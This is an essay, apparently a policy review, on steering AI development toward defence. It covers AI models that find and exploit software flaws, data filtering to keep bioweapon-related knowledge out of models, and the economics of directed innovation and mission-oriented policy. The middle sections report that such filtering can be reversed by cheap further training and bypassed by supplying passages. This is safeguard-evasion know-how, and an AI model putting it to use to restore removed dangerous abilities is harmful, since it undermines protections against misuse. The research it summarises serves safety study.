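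AI that finds software flaws is the hardest case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found thousands of apparently serious vulnerabilities and a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. Lack of skill is therefore less of a barrier to attackers than it used to be.

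A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A funder of defence would hope for that gap, but it didn't last. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model much better at patching.

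The size of the resulting danger is less clear. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. But the model got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics also point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without a catastrophe following. One launch without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, but it is a reason not to treat benchmark scores as a measure of harm.

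Labelling a model that finds software flaws "cybersecurity" gives a funder reason to examine it closely, but doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. That depends heavily on who gets the model first and whether they can fix the flaws it finds. A funder relying on the label would also have missed the training that produced the skill, because that training was aimed at general ability.

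Corsi and colleagues avoid sorting applications into safe and dangerous ones, because the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They propose assessing six factors instead: raw capability, access, how easily people can adapt the system, how it spreads, its safeguards, and the society around it. They based the list on known examples and did not test whether it predicts harm, so it is best used as a checklist. Some of the answers can also change after a funder has paid, for instance if the developer publishes the model's weights.

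### Leaving dangerous subjects out of training

If sector labels can't separate good uses from bad ones, developers may be able to separate abilities instead, by leaving dangerous subjects out of a model's training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable values a model learns), on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text).

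A keyword search first cleared more than 90% of the documents because they contained few or no suspect terms. In one version, the team threw out the rest. In another, the team used a small classifier, a model that sorts text, to identify harmless documents among those flagged, and restored them for the last phase of training. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

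The team tested the models on questions about dual-use biology, after removing those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. When the questions came without a list of answers to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards after learning the material.

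Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how precisely developers can separate related fields of knowledge. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing weapons knowledge while keeping science. They filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of discarding whole documents. An unfiltered model could match the performance of their largest token-filtered models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology questions.

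This is good evidence for the first premise, that people can separate uses of AI, because separating medicine from biology worked even though the two overlap a great deal. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers chose medicine because models that small are too weak to be tested for dangerous abilities.

With filtering, a company that wants one model for vaccine researchers and another for the public has to train both. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, avoided this by giving one model detachable parts, each specialised in virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or a less common programming language. Removing a part took away much of the model's knowledge of that subject. The method worked about as well as training five separate filtered models and used a fifth of the training compute.

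The detachable parts had a bigger advantage when the researchers labelled only half of the training text, which matters because nobody can correctly label everything on the internet. On the subjects the researchers wanted to remove, the filtered models performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while the models with detachable parts performed as well as one 60% of the way through.

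Roland and colleagues warn that wanted and unwanted abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap substantially. Repairing and exploiting code seem to be an example. The cybersecurity part of their model learned from research papers, but a model that had never seen such a paper might still find flaws if it were good enough at reading programs.

### How long the separation lasts

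Anyone can modify an open-weight model after its release, so the cost of restoring a missing ability matters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured this cost in protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins, which lowered performance on viral proteins and barely changed it on others. But they could restore the lost performance for under $80 of computing time, even in the largest model.

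They also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, so a safeguard can be over ten times as durable as the alternatives and still be cheap to undo. These figures assume that someone already has suitable data and the skill to use it. The tests also measured predictions about proteins, and making such predictions is far short of building a weapon. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of recovery rose with model size and could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

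The filtering affected some viruses much more than others. In the largest model, one viral family accounted for about 78% of the lost performance on the basic language-modelling test. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the filtering hardly affected performance for some other families. A developer who reported only the average effect could give a false impression of how well the filter protected against a particular virus.

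Filtering may also remove less than it seems to. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) still found information inside the model that could predict the effects of mutations and a virus's virulence about as well as a model trained without filtering.

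More recent work has made filtering harder to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out a subject and also suppressed it during training. Bringing a 1-billion-parameter model's performance on medical text up to an unfiltered model's level then took over 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the largest protein model, which nobody has shown, the $80 would become $1,600. That might put off a casual user, but an organised group could easily afford it.

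A model can also use dangerous information it never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions well when given the relevant passage, as they might be after a web search. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still rates filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, but recommends combining it with others, partly because researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

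Separating dangerous abilities from beneficial ones can also hinder defenders. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that broadly suppressing dual-use abilities could impede medicine, public health and defensive research. Vaccine designers, for example, are among those who most need a model with strong virology abilities. Putting dual-use abilities in detachable parts of a model could help if the company controls who gets the full version, but safety would then depend on access controls again.

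A narrow model such as the mammogram reader avoids many of these difficulties when the task allows it. In biological design, however, narrow models may be worse in some respects, because they are smaller and easier to modify, and their developers usually release the weights. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found safeguards in only 3%.

### How much carries over from one subject to another

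The risk from shared capability depends on how much a model learns about one subject from training on another. For example, Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories. A model that had never seen a story about a deadline could predict the text of such stories as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training, presumably because the task mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English.

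Roland and colleagues tested models of between 50 million and 5 billion parameters on dual-use subjects, and found that leaving a subject out of training reduced performance on it more in larger models. They suggest that small models improve mainly by learning general language, which is useful in every subject, while larger ones gain more from specialised knowledge.

The protein experiments show both limited and substantial spillover. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some families of virus out of the training data, performance fell mostly on those families. But further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins also improved the filtered model's predictions about viral ones. It recovered 63% of the performance it had lost through filtering on one set of tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so it stayed ahead.

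Mythos Preview is evidence of much stronger spillover, because general progress in coding and reasoning made it skilled at attacking software. The most likely explanation is that facts about a particular virus have few other uses, while reasoning and programming are useful almost everywhere. If so, developers will find it easier to keep specialist biology out of a model than the ability to exploit software. The filtering experiments used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they can't show whether a model that reasons much better could work out what the filter removed.

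### Does defensive work mostly help attackers?

Bengio and colleagues warn that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up attacks. They cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. They say only that attacks may speed up and don't estimate by how much, so the warning is a reason to examine defensive projects rather than reject them.

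People also worried that fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash, would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues say that fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, but are now a critical part of defence. They expect AI to eventually favour defenders too, although attackers may benefit more at first if labs release models carelessly. The precedent is encouraging, but fuzzers only find crashes, while Mythos Preview can also write attacks that exploit the flaws it finds.

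The case for worrying less about spillover is strongest for tools peripheral to AI research. Forethought gives the example of automated negotiation software, which could speed up AI in general by adding to hype and attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small.

Britain's eight tutoring contracts are worth at most £2.4 million in total, roughly 1% of the cost of a leading general model if that cost is around $300 million. Even if one AI lab won every contract and spent nothing on the tutors, the money would hardly speed up its next model. But if whole sectors, such as hospitals and schools, became large, dependable customers of the labs, the revenue could justify far more investment than any grant.

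Helping people use existing tools should add even less to the danger. A programme that trains radiographers to use a mammogram reader, or helps a water company install patches, does almost nothing to improve the underlying model.

The same reasoning applies to some of the work on AI that finds software flaws. Cyber-defence funding can't keep attack skills out of the next general model if those skills come from ordinary progress in coding. But if labs will make that progress anyway, a grant for checking and installing repairs adds little to the danger. A grant to train a stronger coding model would need much closer scrutiny.

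Forethought makes an exception for applications that could noticeably speed up AI progress as a whole, such as tools that automate research, because automating research in one area may help automate it in another. Funders then have to weigh getting the tool earlier against having more time to prepare for advanced AI. They will disagree about this because they disagree about how harmful faster AI progress would be. An AI scientist for cancer research would probably raise this problem, even though it is in the same sector as the mammogram reader. It would need to plan experiments and interpret results, and those skills would be useful in many other kinds of research.

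## What makes innovation change direction

Funding a project that helps defenders far more than attackers may still change nothing, because companies might have built the same tool by the same date, or researchers might take the grant and carry on as before. Economists study this problem as directed technical change, the theory of why innovation goes in one direction rather than another. The theory goes back at least to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when something becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

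### Price, market size and path dependence

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) gives a simple version of the theory. Its model has two technologies and a fixed number of scientists, who work on whichever pays better. Because the number is fixed, every scientist who joins one technology leaves the other.

The price effect draws scientists towards whatever is scarce, because scarce things sell for more. Acemoglu cites research on the American Dust Bowl, when erosion ruined much of the soil in the Midwest and agricultural innovation then shifted towards the crops that had suffered most.

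The market-size effect draws scientists towards whatever has the most customers. During the American Civil War, the Union navy cut off Britain's supply of Southern cotton, so its mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines couldn't handle. Inventors then patented many improvements to spinning, but not to weaving, which had gained no new market.

Price and market size often pull inventors in opposite directions. If people can easily switch between the technologies, prices barely move and inventors go to the bigger market. If they can't, a shortage raises the price sharply and inventors go where the shortage is.

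Finding software flaws and repairing them are poor substitutes for each other. If AI makes finding flaws much cheaper, repair becomes the bottleneck, and companies should want to sell more repairs even without a grant. But somebody has to pay for those repairs, and a water company that skips a patch saves money while its customers bear much of the harm from an attack.

Past discoveries in a field also usually make the next one easier, which economists call path dependence. Acemoglu measures this with δ (delta). When δ is zero, knowledge from both fields contributes equally to new work in either. As δ approaches one, new work in each field comes to draw only on that field's own past discoveries. If path dependence is strong enough to outweigh the price effect, all the scientists end up in one field, and a small incentive won't move any of them to the other.

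### How far the market can miss

Acemoglu compares the mix of technologies that a market produces with the mix that would be best for society:

n<sub>SP</sub> / n<sub>EQ</sub> = [ (μ<sub>1</sub>/μ<sub>2</sub>) × (1 + μ<sub>2</sub>)/(1 + μ<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − τ<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − τ<sub>1</sub>) ]<sup>σ/(1 − δσ)</sup>

- n is the level of technology 2, the more harmful one, divided by the level of technology 1. The market produces n<sub>EQ</sub>. A planner who counted the harm, but could only move scientists around, would choose n<sub>SP</sub>.
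- μ (mu) is the markup, so 0.5 means that the price is 50% above the cost of production.
- τ (tau) is the harm from advancing a technology, as a share of the economic gain from the same advance.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one technology, or strictly the labour that works with it, can replace the other.
- δ is the strength of path dependence. The formula holds only when δ is less than 1/σ.

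Suppose the markups are equal, so they cancel out, technology 1 does no harm, and the harm from technology 2 offsets 30% of its benefit. The bracket is then 0.7. If σ is 1.5 and δ is 0.2, the exponent is 1.5/(1 − 0.3), or 2.14, and 0.7<sup>2.14</sup> is about 0.47, so the best ratio of harmful to harmless technology is a little under half the market's ratio. If the market develops both equally, society would do better with 47 units of the harmful technology for every 100 of the harmless one.

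Substitution and path dependence amplify the correction, which makes it bigger than the harm. The result is very sensitive to δ, which is hard to measure. The ratio would be 0.59 with no path dependence and 0.12 with δ at 0.5.

Acemoglu estimated the ratio for three real choices, using data on patents and medical research. These are the results from the five-year data:

| Choice (more distorted option first) | Cause of the distortion | Best ratio ÷ market ratio | Estimated welfare loss |
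|---|---|---|---|
| Automation or tools that help workers | Harm term of 0.07, from lost jobs | 0.82 | About 1% |
| Curing disease or preventing it | Markups of 170% and 46% | 0.43 | 5–6% of health consumption |
| Dirty or clean energy | Harm term of 0.13, from climate damage in the US | 0.44 | 2–3% |

In the health result, companies put too much effort into cures because cures earn higher markups than prevention, not because of any difference in danger. Acemoglu counts makers of diagnostic tests and vaccines as preventive, so the mammogram reader is probably one of the neglected technologies.

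Including climate damage to the whole world raises the harm term for dirty energy to 0.94 and lowers the best ratio almost to zero. At a harm term of one, advancing a technology does as much harm as good, and the best amount under the formula is zero. Some dangerous AI capabilities may be in that range, but that is hard to know. Acemoglu could use a published estimate of $185 in damage per tonne of carbon, but an economist studying an AI model that finds software flaws would have to estimate the probability of attacks that have never happened and the damage they would do.

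The model also assumes a fixed pool of scientists, so it can show how to divide research between two fields but not whether society should do less research in total or delay it.

Acemoglu urges ample caution about the estimates. He takes a position between economists who trust the market to choose and Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments can innovate as well as companies. If officials can measure harm or markups, they can adjust incentives without guessing which inventions will succeed, something they may be worse at than the market. Acemoglu accepts that interest groups may capture such a policy, as they have captured much industrial policy.

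### Vaccines, drugs and cars

Some of the clearest evidence that incentives redirect research comes from policies that had another purpose. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases more profitable. In 1986 the government introduced a fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance for older people, began paying the full cost of flu vaccination. All three policies aimed to get more people to use existing vaccines, so any new research was a side effect.

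Finkelstein compared new clinical trials for these diseases from 1983 to 1999 with trials for up to 26 other diseases that the policies didn't affect. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year for each disease, about 2.5 times the earlier rate of 0.5. The increase began after about a year and continued to the end of the data, which suggests that companies were doing new work and not just bringing forward trials they had already planned. Once a policy had been in place for seven years, regulators were also approving 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year for each disease.

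This supports the third premise, that money and rules can change what gets developed, but only for the last stage of development. Finkelstein found no effect on animal testing or patents, perhaps because companies already had candidates they could put into human trials. Companies spent only about 6 cents more a year on research for every extra dollar of expected annual revenue. For most of the diseases, the new research was socially wasteful because companies were mainly taking customers from one another. In one case, though, the new research was worth more than the extra vaccinations the policy aimed for.

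A purchase commitment, in which a government promises to buy a vaccine that doesn't exist yet, relies on the same incentive, so it should work best when the science is nearly ready. A guaranteed market for code repair would probably lead a company with a prototype to finish it, but is less likely to make anyone start basic research on proving that software is correct.

Finkelstein also found no sign that the extra trials drew resources away from other vaccines. Drug companies had plenty of capital and could recruit more volunteers. AI developers depend on advanced chips and a limited number of skilled people, so a subsidised AI project is more likely to displace other work. This could reduce risk if the displaced work is dangerous, or increase risk if the engineers leave another defensive project.

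The link between sales and invention is hard to study because a good drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, addressed this problem by using the ageing of America's baby boomers, which changed the demand for different drugs for reasons unrelated to science. A 1% increase in the potential market, meaning the market predicted from age and income alone, led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Actual sales also grew by about 4%, so innovation rose roughly in proportion to the actual market.

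Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, and Acemoglu and Linn found that drug companies respond to changes in demand 10 to 20 years before they happen. Demand from an ageing population is unusually easy to predict. A government programme that the next minister might cancel is a much weaker signal of future demand, and no AI company can forecast demand for its tools two decades from now.

The size of a market also depends on what people can pay. Acemoglu reports that medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Charities that fund vaccines for poor countries are therefore less likely to pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

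Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, tested whether fuel prices change what car engineers invent. They compared clean patents, such as those for electric and hybrid cars, with dirty ones for combustion engines across 80 countries. They estimated the fuel price each company faced by weighting national prices according to where it had patented before, a rough guide to where it sold cars (Hémous, 2024, *Green Innovation*). Companies that faced higher prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to keep working on whichever kind of technology they had worked on before.

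Hémous separates dirty patents that make engines more efficient from purely dirty ones, which don't. A 10% higher fuel price reduced purely dirty patents by around 8% but had no clear effect on the efficiency patents. In Acemoglu's reanalysis of the same data, which covers 3,412 firms, a 1% change in the fuel price shifted the long-run balance between dirty and clean technology by 1.2% to 1.9%.

A fuel tax redirects research without officials having to choose which inventions to support. Buterin's proposal to make AI developers and users liable for harm would work similarly, by making dangerous AI more expensive to develop and use. But drivers pay for fuel every week, whereas a mass attack may happen only once and cost more than the responsible company owns. Companies might respond much less to the threat of damages that they don't expect to pay in full.

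Incentives can also lose their effect when conditions change. Acemoglu reports that green patents surged while natural gas was expensive and declined once the American shale boom made it cheap.

### What it takes to move a scientist

Grants influence people more directly than taxes do, but scientists are reluctant to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond when the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, offers money for a particular topic, and found that it takes substantial funding to get a scientist to move even to a slightly different one.

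Whether a scientist applies for a targeted grant depends less on the size of the budget than on how well the topic fits their earlier work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity between the two affects the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Most applicants are therefore likely to be scientists whose work was already close to the topic.

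Myers found that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may still make them worth the extra cost.

A funder who wants better tools for code repair should therefore start with people who already work on software security. Getting an expert on image generation to switch would probably cost much more. Students could be cheaper to influence than either, since the high costs of switching apply to people who have already begun their careers. AI researchers may also move more easily than biologists because they need less specialised equipment, but Myers's data can't show whether they do.

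### Whether redirection needs a big push

Path dependence could make modest funding useless. In a 2012 model by Acemoglu, Aghion and two colleagues, fossil fuels are so far ahead that scientists keep working on them, which extends their lead. Government support for clean technology then achieves almost nothing unless it is a "big push", large enough to make the technology competitive.

Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, argues that models of this kind usually leave out the knowledge that passes between technologies. For example, Tesla's engineers made their first prototype by replacing a petrol car's engine with batteries, and the inventors of the modern solar cell built on earlier semiconductor research on silicon.

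Donald estimated these spillovers from citations between US patents and added them to a model of transport and electricity. The model expresses subsidies as a percentage of the usual gap between an innovation's value to society and what its inventor earns from it. Without spillovers, the best subsidies for clean innovation start at 347.5% of that gap in transport and 210.4% in electricity. With spillovers, and with a carbon price that covers the full damage from emissions, they average 38.4% and 66% over the first century. When checked against the 2010s, the version with spillovers reproduced clean technology's growing market share, while the version without them wrongly predicted that dirty technology would become more entrenched.

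Smaller subsidies can work, but slowly. Donald simulated a carbon price of $51 combined with a subsidy equivalent to a 30% tax credit. The quality of clean technology relative to dirty technology eventually almost doubles, but half of the change takes 83 years in transport and 97 in electricity. In this model, no policy produces a change that is both fast and large.

Those timescales come from cars and power stations, and software changes much faster. The lesson about spillovers is more useful for AI. A team building a defensive tool can start with the best general model, so funders don't need to pay for a separate AI industry. But strong spillovers also help competitors catch up, which makes washout more likely.

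Subsidizing the safe option also does less when the dangerous option is neither taxed nor restricted. Donald finds that clean subsidies alone are a poor way to cut emissions, partly because better technology makes the whole economy grow and use more energy. Conversely, Acemoglu warns that a carbon tax without support for clean research would slow the transition. By analogy, funding for defensive AI would probably achieve more if combined with liability for dangerous uses or limits on them.

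### Steering for workers

Economists who write about steering AI often have aims other than reducing catastrophic risk. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how to guide innovation so that it creates demand for labour and better-paid jobs. Based on their model, they favour inventions that make workers more productive, that help people on lower incomes, and that affect goods for which labour is a large share of the cost.

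Korinek explains the research in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*. The piece contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with assistants that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. Korinek suggests lowering taxes on labour, perhaps introducing new taxes on technology that only replaces workers, and requiring applicants for public research money to assess the effect on jobs.

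The labour market already appears to influence what people invent. Acemoglu found that, across 66 countries, a 1% rise in the ratio of older to younger workers went with a 1.14% shift towards automation technology, as manual workers became scarcer. He also thinks AI researchers' ambition to match human performance draws too much effort into automation.

Technology that is good for workers isn't necessarily safe. An AI assistant that guides a novice through a complicated repair is a success by Korinek and Stiglitz's standard, but the same ability to give beginners expert instructions is why people worry about AI and biological weapons. A self-driving lorry may be worse for workers, but it gives almost no help to someone trying to cause an epidemic.

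Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as technology reduces the value of labour, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, especially where the welfare system is inefficient. Beyond a critical threshold, its benefits decline and governments do better to redistribute more income. If machines can do nearly everything more cheaply than people, a government would have to give up a lot of output to preserve jobs, and it could give people money instead. Steering should then focus more on human well-being than on labour productivity.

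That argument doesn't apply to mass-scale danger, because government transfers can compensate a driver for a lost job but can't undo a pandemic. So more capable AI could weaken the case for steering to protect jobs while strengthening the case for steering to reduce risk.

### Who ends up with the subsidy

Public money for AI in schools or hospitals usually goes to a deployer, the organisation that adapts a model for its users. The deployer often rents the model from a developer, which can respond to the funding by charging more. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this relationship mathematically. In the paper's analysis, the developer sets a fee and decides how much technical information to share. The deployer adapts the model and gradually gets better at working with it, and a rival developer arrives later.

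A small subsidy can benefit the developer, its rival, the deployer and consumers. Suppose the developer charges a high fee and withholds information so that the deployer can't easily switch to the rival. The subsidy increases use of the model, which can make it more profitable for the developer to share all of that information and earn as much as possible before the rival arrives.

The same subsidy can also backfire. A developer may be charging a low fee so that the deployer learns its model and stays with it. When a subsidy increases use, charging a higher fee right away becomes more attractive than building loyalty. In some cases the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and also shares less information. For example, if the fee was $10 and the government pays $2 of it, the developer might raise the fee to $13. The deployer then pays $11, a dollar more than before the subsidy,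 and has less information to help it adapt the model. Xu and colleagues show that this can leave society worse off even before counting the cost to taxpayers.

This result is theoretical, so it shows that the problem could happen but not how often it does. Eight tutoring contracts are surely too small to change an AI lab's prices, but a national scheme that paid part of every school's AI bill might change them. A government could reduce the danger by fixing the price of the model in the contract, or by paying for things whose price the developer doesn't control, such as training teachers. It could also require tutoring companies to build products that work with several models.

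### Where small sums can matter

Targeted programmes spend very little compared with the industry they are meant to steer. The largest technology companies together invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, much of it in chips and data centres that serve every kind of use. The OpenAI Foundation's plan to invest at least $1 billion in a year is one of the largest philanthropic efforts, but $1 billion is only a third of 1% of a $300 billion total. It would pay for about three leading general models at $300 million each, while Britain's £100 million for its AI biosecurity laboratory would not pay for one.

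Governments have sometimes tried to redirect a technology with much more money than the $25 billion the OpenAI Foundation has committed to curing diseases and AI resilience. Donald notes that the United States was on track to spend roughly $360 billion on clean technology under the Inflation Reduction Act. The Foundation's entire commitment is about 7% of that.

A funder with a small budget therefore can't outbid the market for general AI, but it may be able to change a small field. Finkelstein put the cost of a new vaccine trial at $16.2 million in 1999 prices, so the three policies drew in roughly $20 million of extra research a year for each disease. A large foundation could afford that. The same amount would be negligible next to a leading AI lab's budget, but it might be a large share of total spending on a task such as testing software patches for water-treatment equipment. Small grants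 are also more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen where the people who benefit can't pay, and where researchers already have the right skills but no customer.

Rules can create that customer. The CDC's advice on hepatitis B raised expected vaccine revenue by $518 million a year without funding any research. A law requiring utilities to fix known software flaws within a month, or every DNA supplier to screen its orders, could create a market for defensive tools in the same way. The details of the law would matter, because vaccine makers mostly responded to their larger market by competing for each other's customers. If utilities only had to own a repair tool, they would probably buy the cheapest one. Requiring them to prove they had fixed the flaws would give them a reason to buy one that works.

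## Organising research around public missions

A law that makes utilities prove they have fixed their software creates a market for one kind of tool. Governments sometimes act more broadly by choosing a public goal, setting a deadline, and directing research grants, public purchases and regulation towards it. Economists call this mission-oriented innovation policy. The standard example is the Apollo programme. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the moon and bringing him back by the end of the decade, and NASA did it in 1969.

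The economist Mariana Mazzucato has done much to revive the idea. Mazzucato (2018), in *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, places a mission somewhere between a grand challenge and a single project. Protecting the oceans is a challenge with no clear end point, while a study of one biodegradable plastic is a project that achieves little on its own. A plastic-free ocean is a mission, which would need new materials, better ways of collecting waste, and changes in how people recycle. The EU later set a more modest target of cutting plastic litter at sea by at least half by 2030, which Mazzucato (2025) cites in *Directing Growth*.

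### How a mission works

According to the 2018 report, a good mission matters to much of the public and has a target and a date, so anyone can check whether it has succeeded. It is hard enough that companies wouldn't attempt it alone, but feasible at least in theory. It involves several industries and academic fields, and more than one technology could achieve it.

That last condition means the government picks the problem and leaves the solution open. It pays for several projects that try different approaches, expects some to fail, and releases the money in stages. Suppose ten teams each need £1 million to build a prototype and another £9 million to finish the product. Funding all ten to the end would cost £100 million, while funding ten prototypes and then finishing the best three would cost £37 million. The saving is only worthwhile if officials can tell which prototypes are best, so Mazzucato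 wants public agencies to employ their own technical experts instead of relying on consultants.

Economists usually justify government action as a way to fix market failures, such as a factory not paying for the pollution it causes. Mazzucato thinks governments should also shape markets, by deciding which problems deserve investment and then acting as funder, customer and regulator. Companies are likely to invest more of their own money once they can see where long-term public funding is going.

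In return, companies should accept conditions. *Directing Growth* gives several examples. The German state bank KfW tied loans for steelmakers to commitments to cut carbon. Britain's support for the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine came with terms that kept prices affordable and limited profits during the pandemic. The US CHIPS and Science Act offered about $53 billion for semiconductors and barred companies from using the money to buy back their own shares. In *The Mission-Oriented Government*, a conversation with Gilman, Mazzucato also argued that the state should share in the gains when companies it backs succeed. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans of similar size to Tesla, which thrived, and to the solar company Solyndra, which went bust. A government stake in Tesla would have more than covered the loss on Solyndra.

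Conditions like these could also make AI safer. A government that lends an AI lab public computing power could require the lab to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, or to give vetted defenders early access to the model. Safety conditions would go beyond Mazzucato's examples, which concern prices, profits and emissions, but they could be written into the same kinds of contract.

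### How missions differ from differential technology development

Missions and differential technology development both give innovation a direction. But designing a mission only requires deciding what society wants and how to get it, not comparing the risks of different technologies. A mission to halve deaths from breast cancer by 2035 could succeed without anyone thinking about the risks from AI. It could even increase those risks if the winning team used the money to build a general AI scientist.

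Missions don't have to slow any technology down, but they can retire one as well as promote one. Mazzucato's 2018 examples include the Energiewende, Germany's shift to clean energy, whose targets included closing the country's nuclear power stations by 2022. The last ones shut in April 2023. The example also shows why it matters to compare risks. A country that shuts its reactors while its coal plants are still running avoids the risk of a rare nuclear disaster, but accepts more of the air pollution that kills people every year.

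The flaw-finder could fit both approaches. Suppose a government announced that by the end of 2028 every large water company would repair critical software flaws within two weeks of learning about them. The goal is concrete and has a deadline, and companies could meet it by using AI, hiring staff or replacing old equipment. It also favours defenders, because success is measured by repairs. But a mission doesn't require officials to check whether the projects they fund are helping attackers, so they would have to do that separately.

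### The critics and Mazzucato's replies

*Seven Reasons Why Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies Seldom Work in Practice* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024) argues that officials rarely know enough to design a mission well. Brazil's government, for example, tried to create a thriving shipbuilding industry without realising that domestic companies lacked the necessary skills. The paper draws on *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy*, a book of studies edited by the same three people.

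Mazzucato answers that officials don't need to know the solution in advance, because competing projects will find it and regular milestones will show when to change course or give up. This deals with part of the problem, but officials still have to choose a sensible goal and be willing to stop.

*Mission Impossible* (Boudreaux 2026), an article in *Public Finance Review*, argues that governments are bad at ending failing projects because they don't suffer from losses as companies do. Britain and France spent 14 years and more than $2 billion on Concorde, a supersonic airliner that never made a profit, while Boeing gave up on its own version in 1971 after five years. However, the US government was paying for most of Boeing's project, which ended after Congress refused to provide more money. This weakens the comparison, which shows that one government stopped sooner than two others did.

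Interest groups can also shape a mission to benefit themselves. Henrekson and colleagues report that Brazilian trade unions secured extensive support for domestic suppliers that couldn't compete globally. Missions may be especially vulnerable because governments design them together with established companies. The problem would be acute for an AI mission, since the companies best able to advise on it also sell the models.

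Critics often base this worry on public choice theory, which treats officials as self-interested, like everyone else. Mazzucato has dismissed the theory as lacking empirical support. Boudreaux replies that a whole literature provides such evidence, including a 1975 study that found signs of overspending and inefficiency in public agencies. The two sides are closer than this suggests. Mazzucato told Gilman that government organisations are prone to capture, and recommended NASA's remedies from the Apollo years. NASA replaced contracts that covered whatever a supplier spent with fixed-price ones, banned excess profits, and worried that outsourcing too much research would leave it unable to judge suppliers' sales claims. A government would find it harder to judge such claims about AI, because a few companies employ many of the people who understand the leading models.

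Money spent on a mission isn't available for anything else, and Henrekson and colleagues say that evaluators usually ignore this opportunity cost. Sweden's Million Homes Program met its target of building a million homes in ten years, for a population of about eight million. But rent control prolonged the housing shortage, and planners paid too little attention to what residents wanted. Henrekson and colleagues also cite a rare study that compared a mission with the alternatives, in which Kantor and Whalley found that the moon programme's positive effects were no greater than those of government investment on the same scale elsewhere.

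Mazzucato argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would probably stop any bold mission, because it can't count benefits that nobody foresees. Apollo lends this some support, since nobody in 1961 could have calculated how much it would do for the microchip. She also argues that a mission that misses its target might still be a partial success if its discoveries helped the wider economy, but this makes it hard to know what would count as failure. Mazzucato treats unexpected spillovers as a bonus, whereas a funder who wants to reduce danger from AI has to worry about them.

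Reaching the moon was a technical problem with a clear end point. Henrekson and colleagues contrast it with "wicked" problems, which are complex, uncertain and spread across several areas of policy. The US campaign to end homelessness, for example, hardly reduced it, despite political consensus and much more money. Mazzucato agrees that social problems are harder than going to the moon, but concludes that they need wider missions, which also change regulation and involve the public. Henrekson and colleagues find almost no evidence that such missions succeed.

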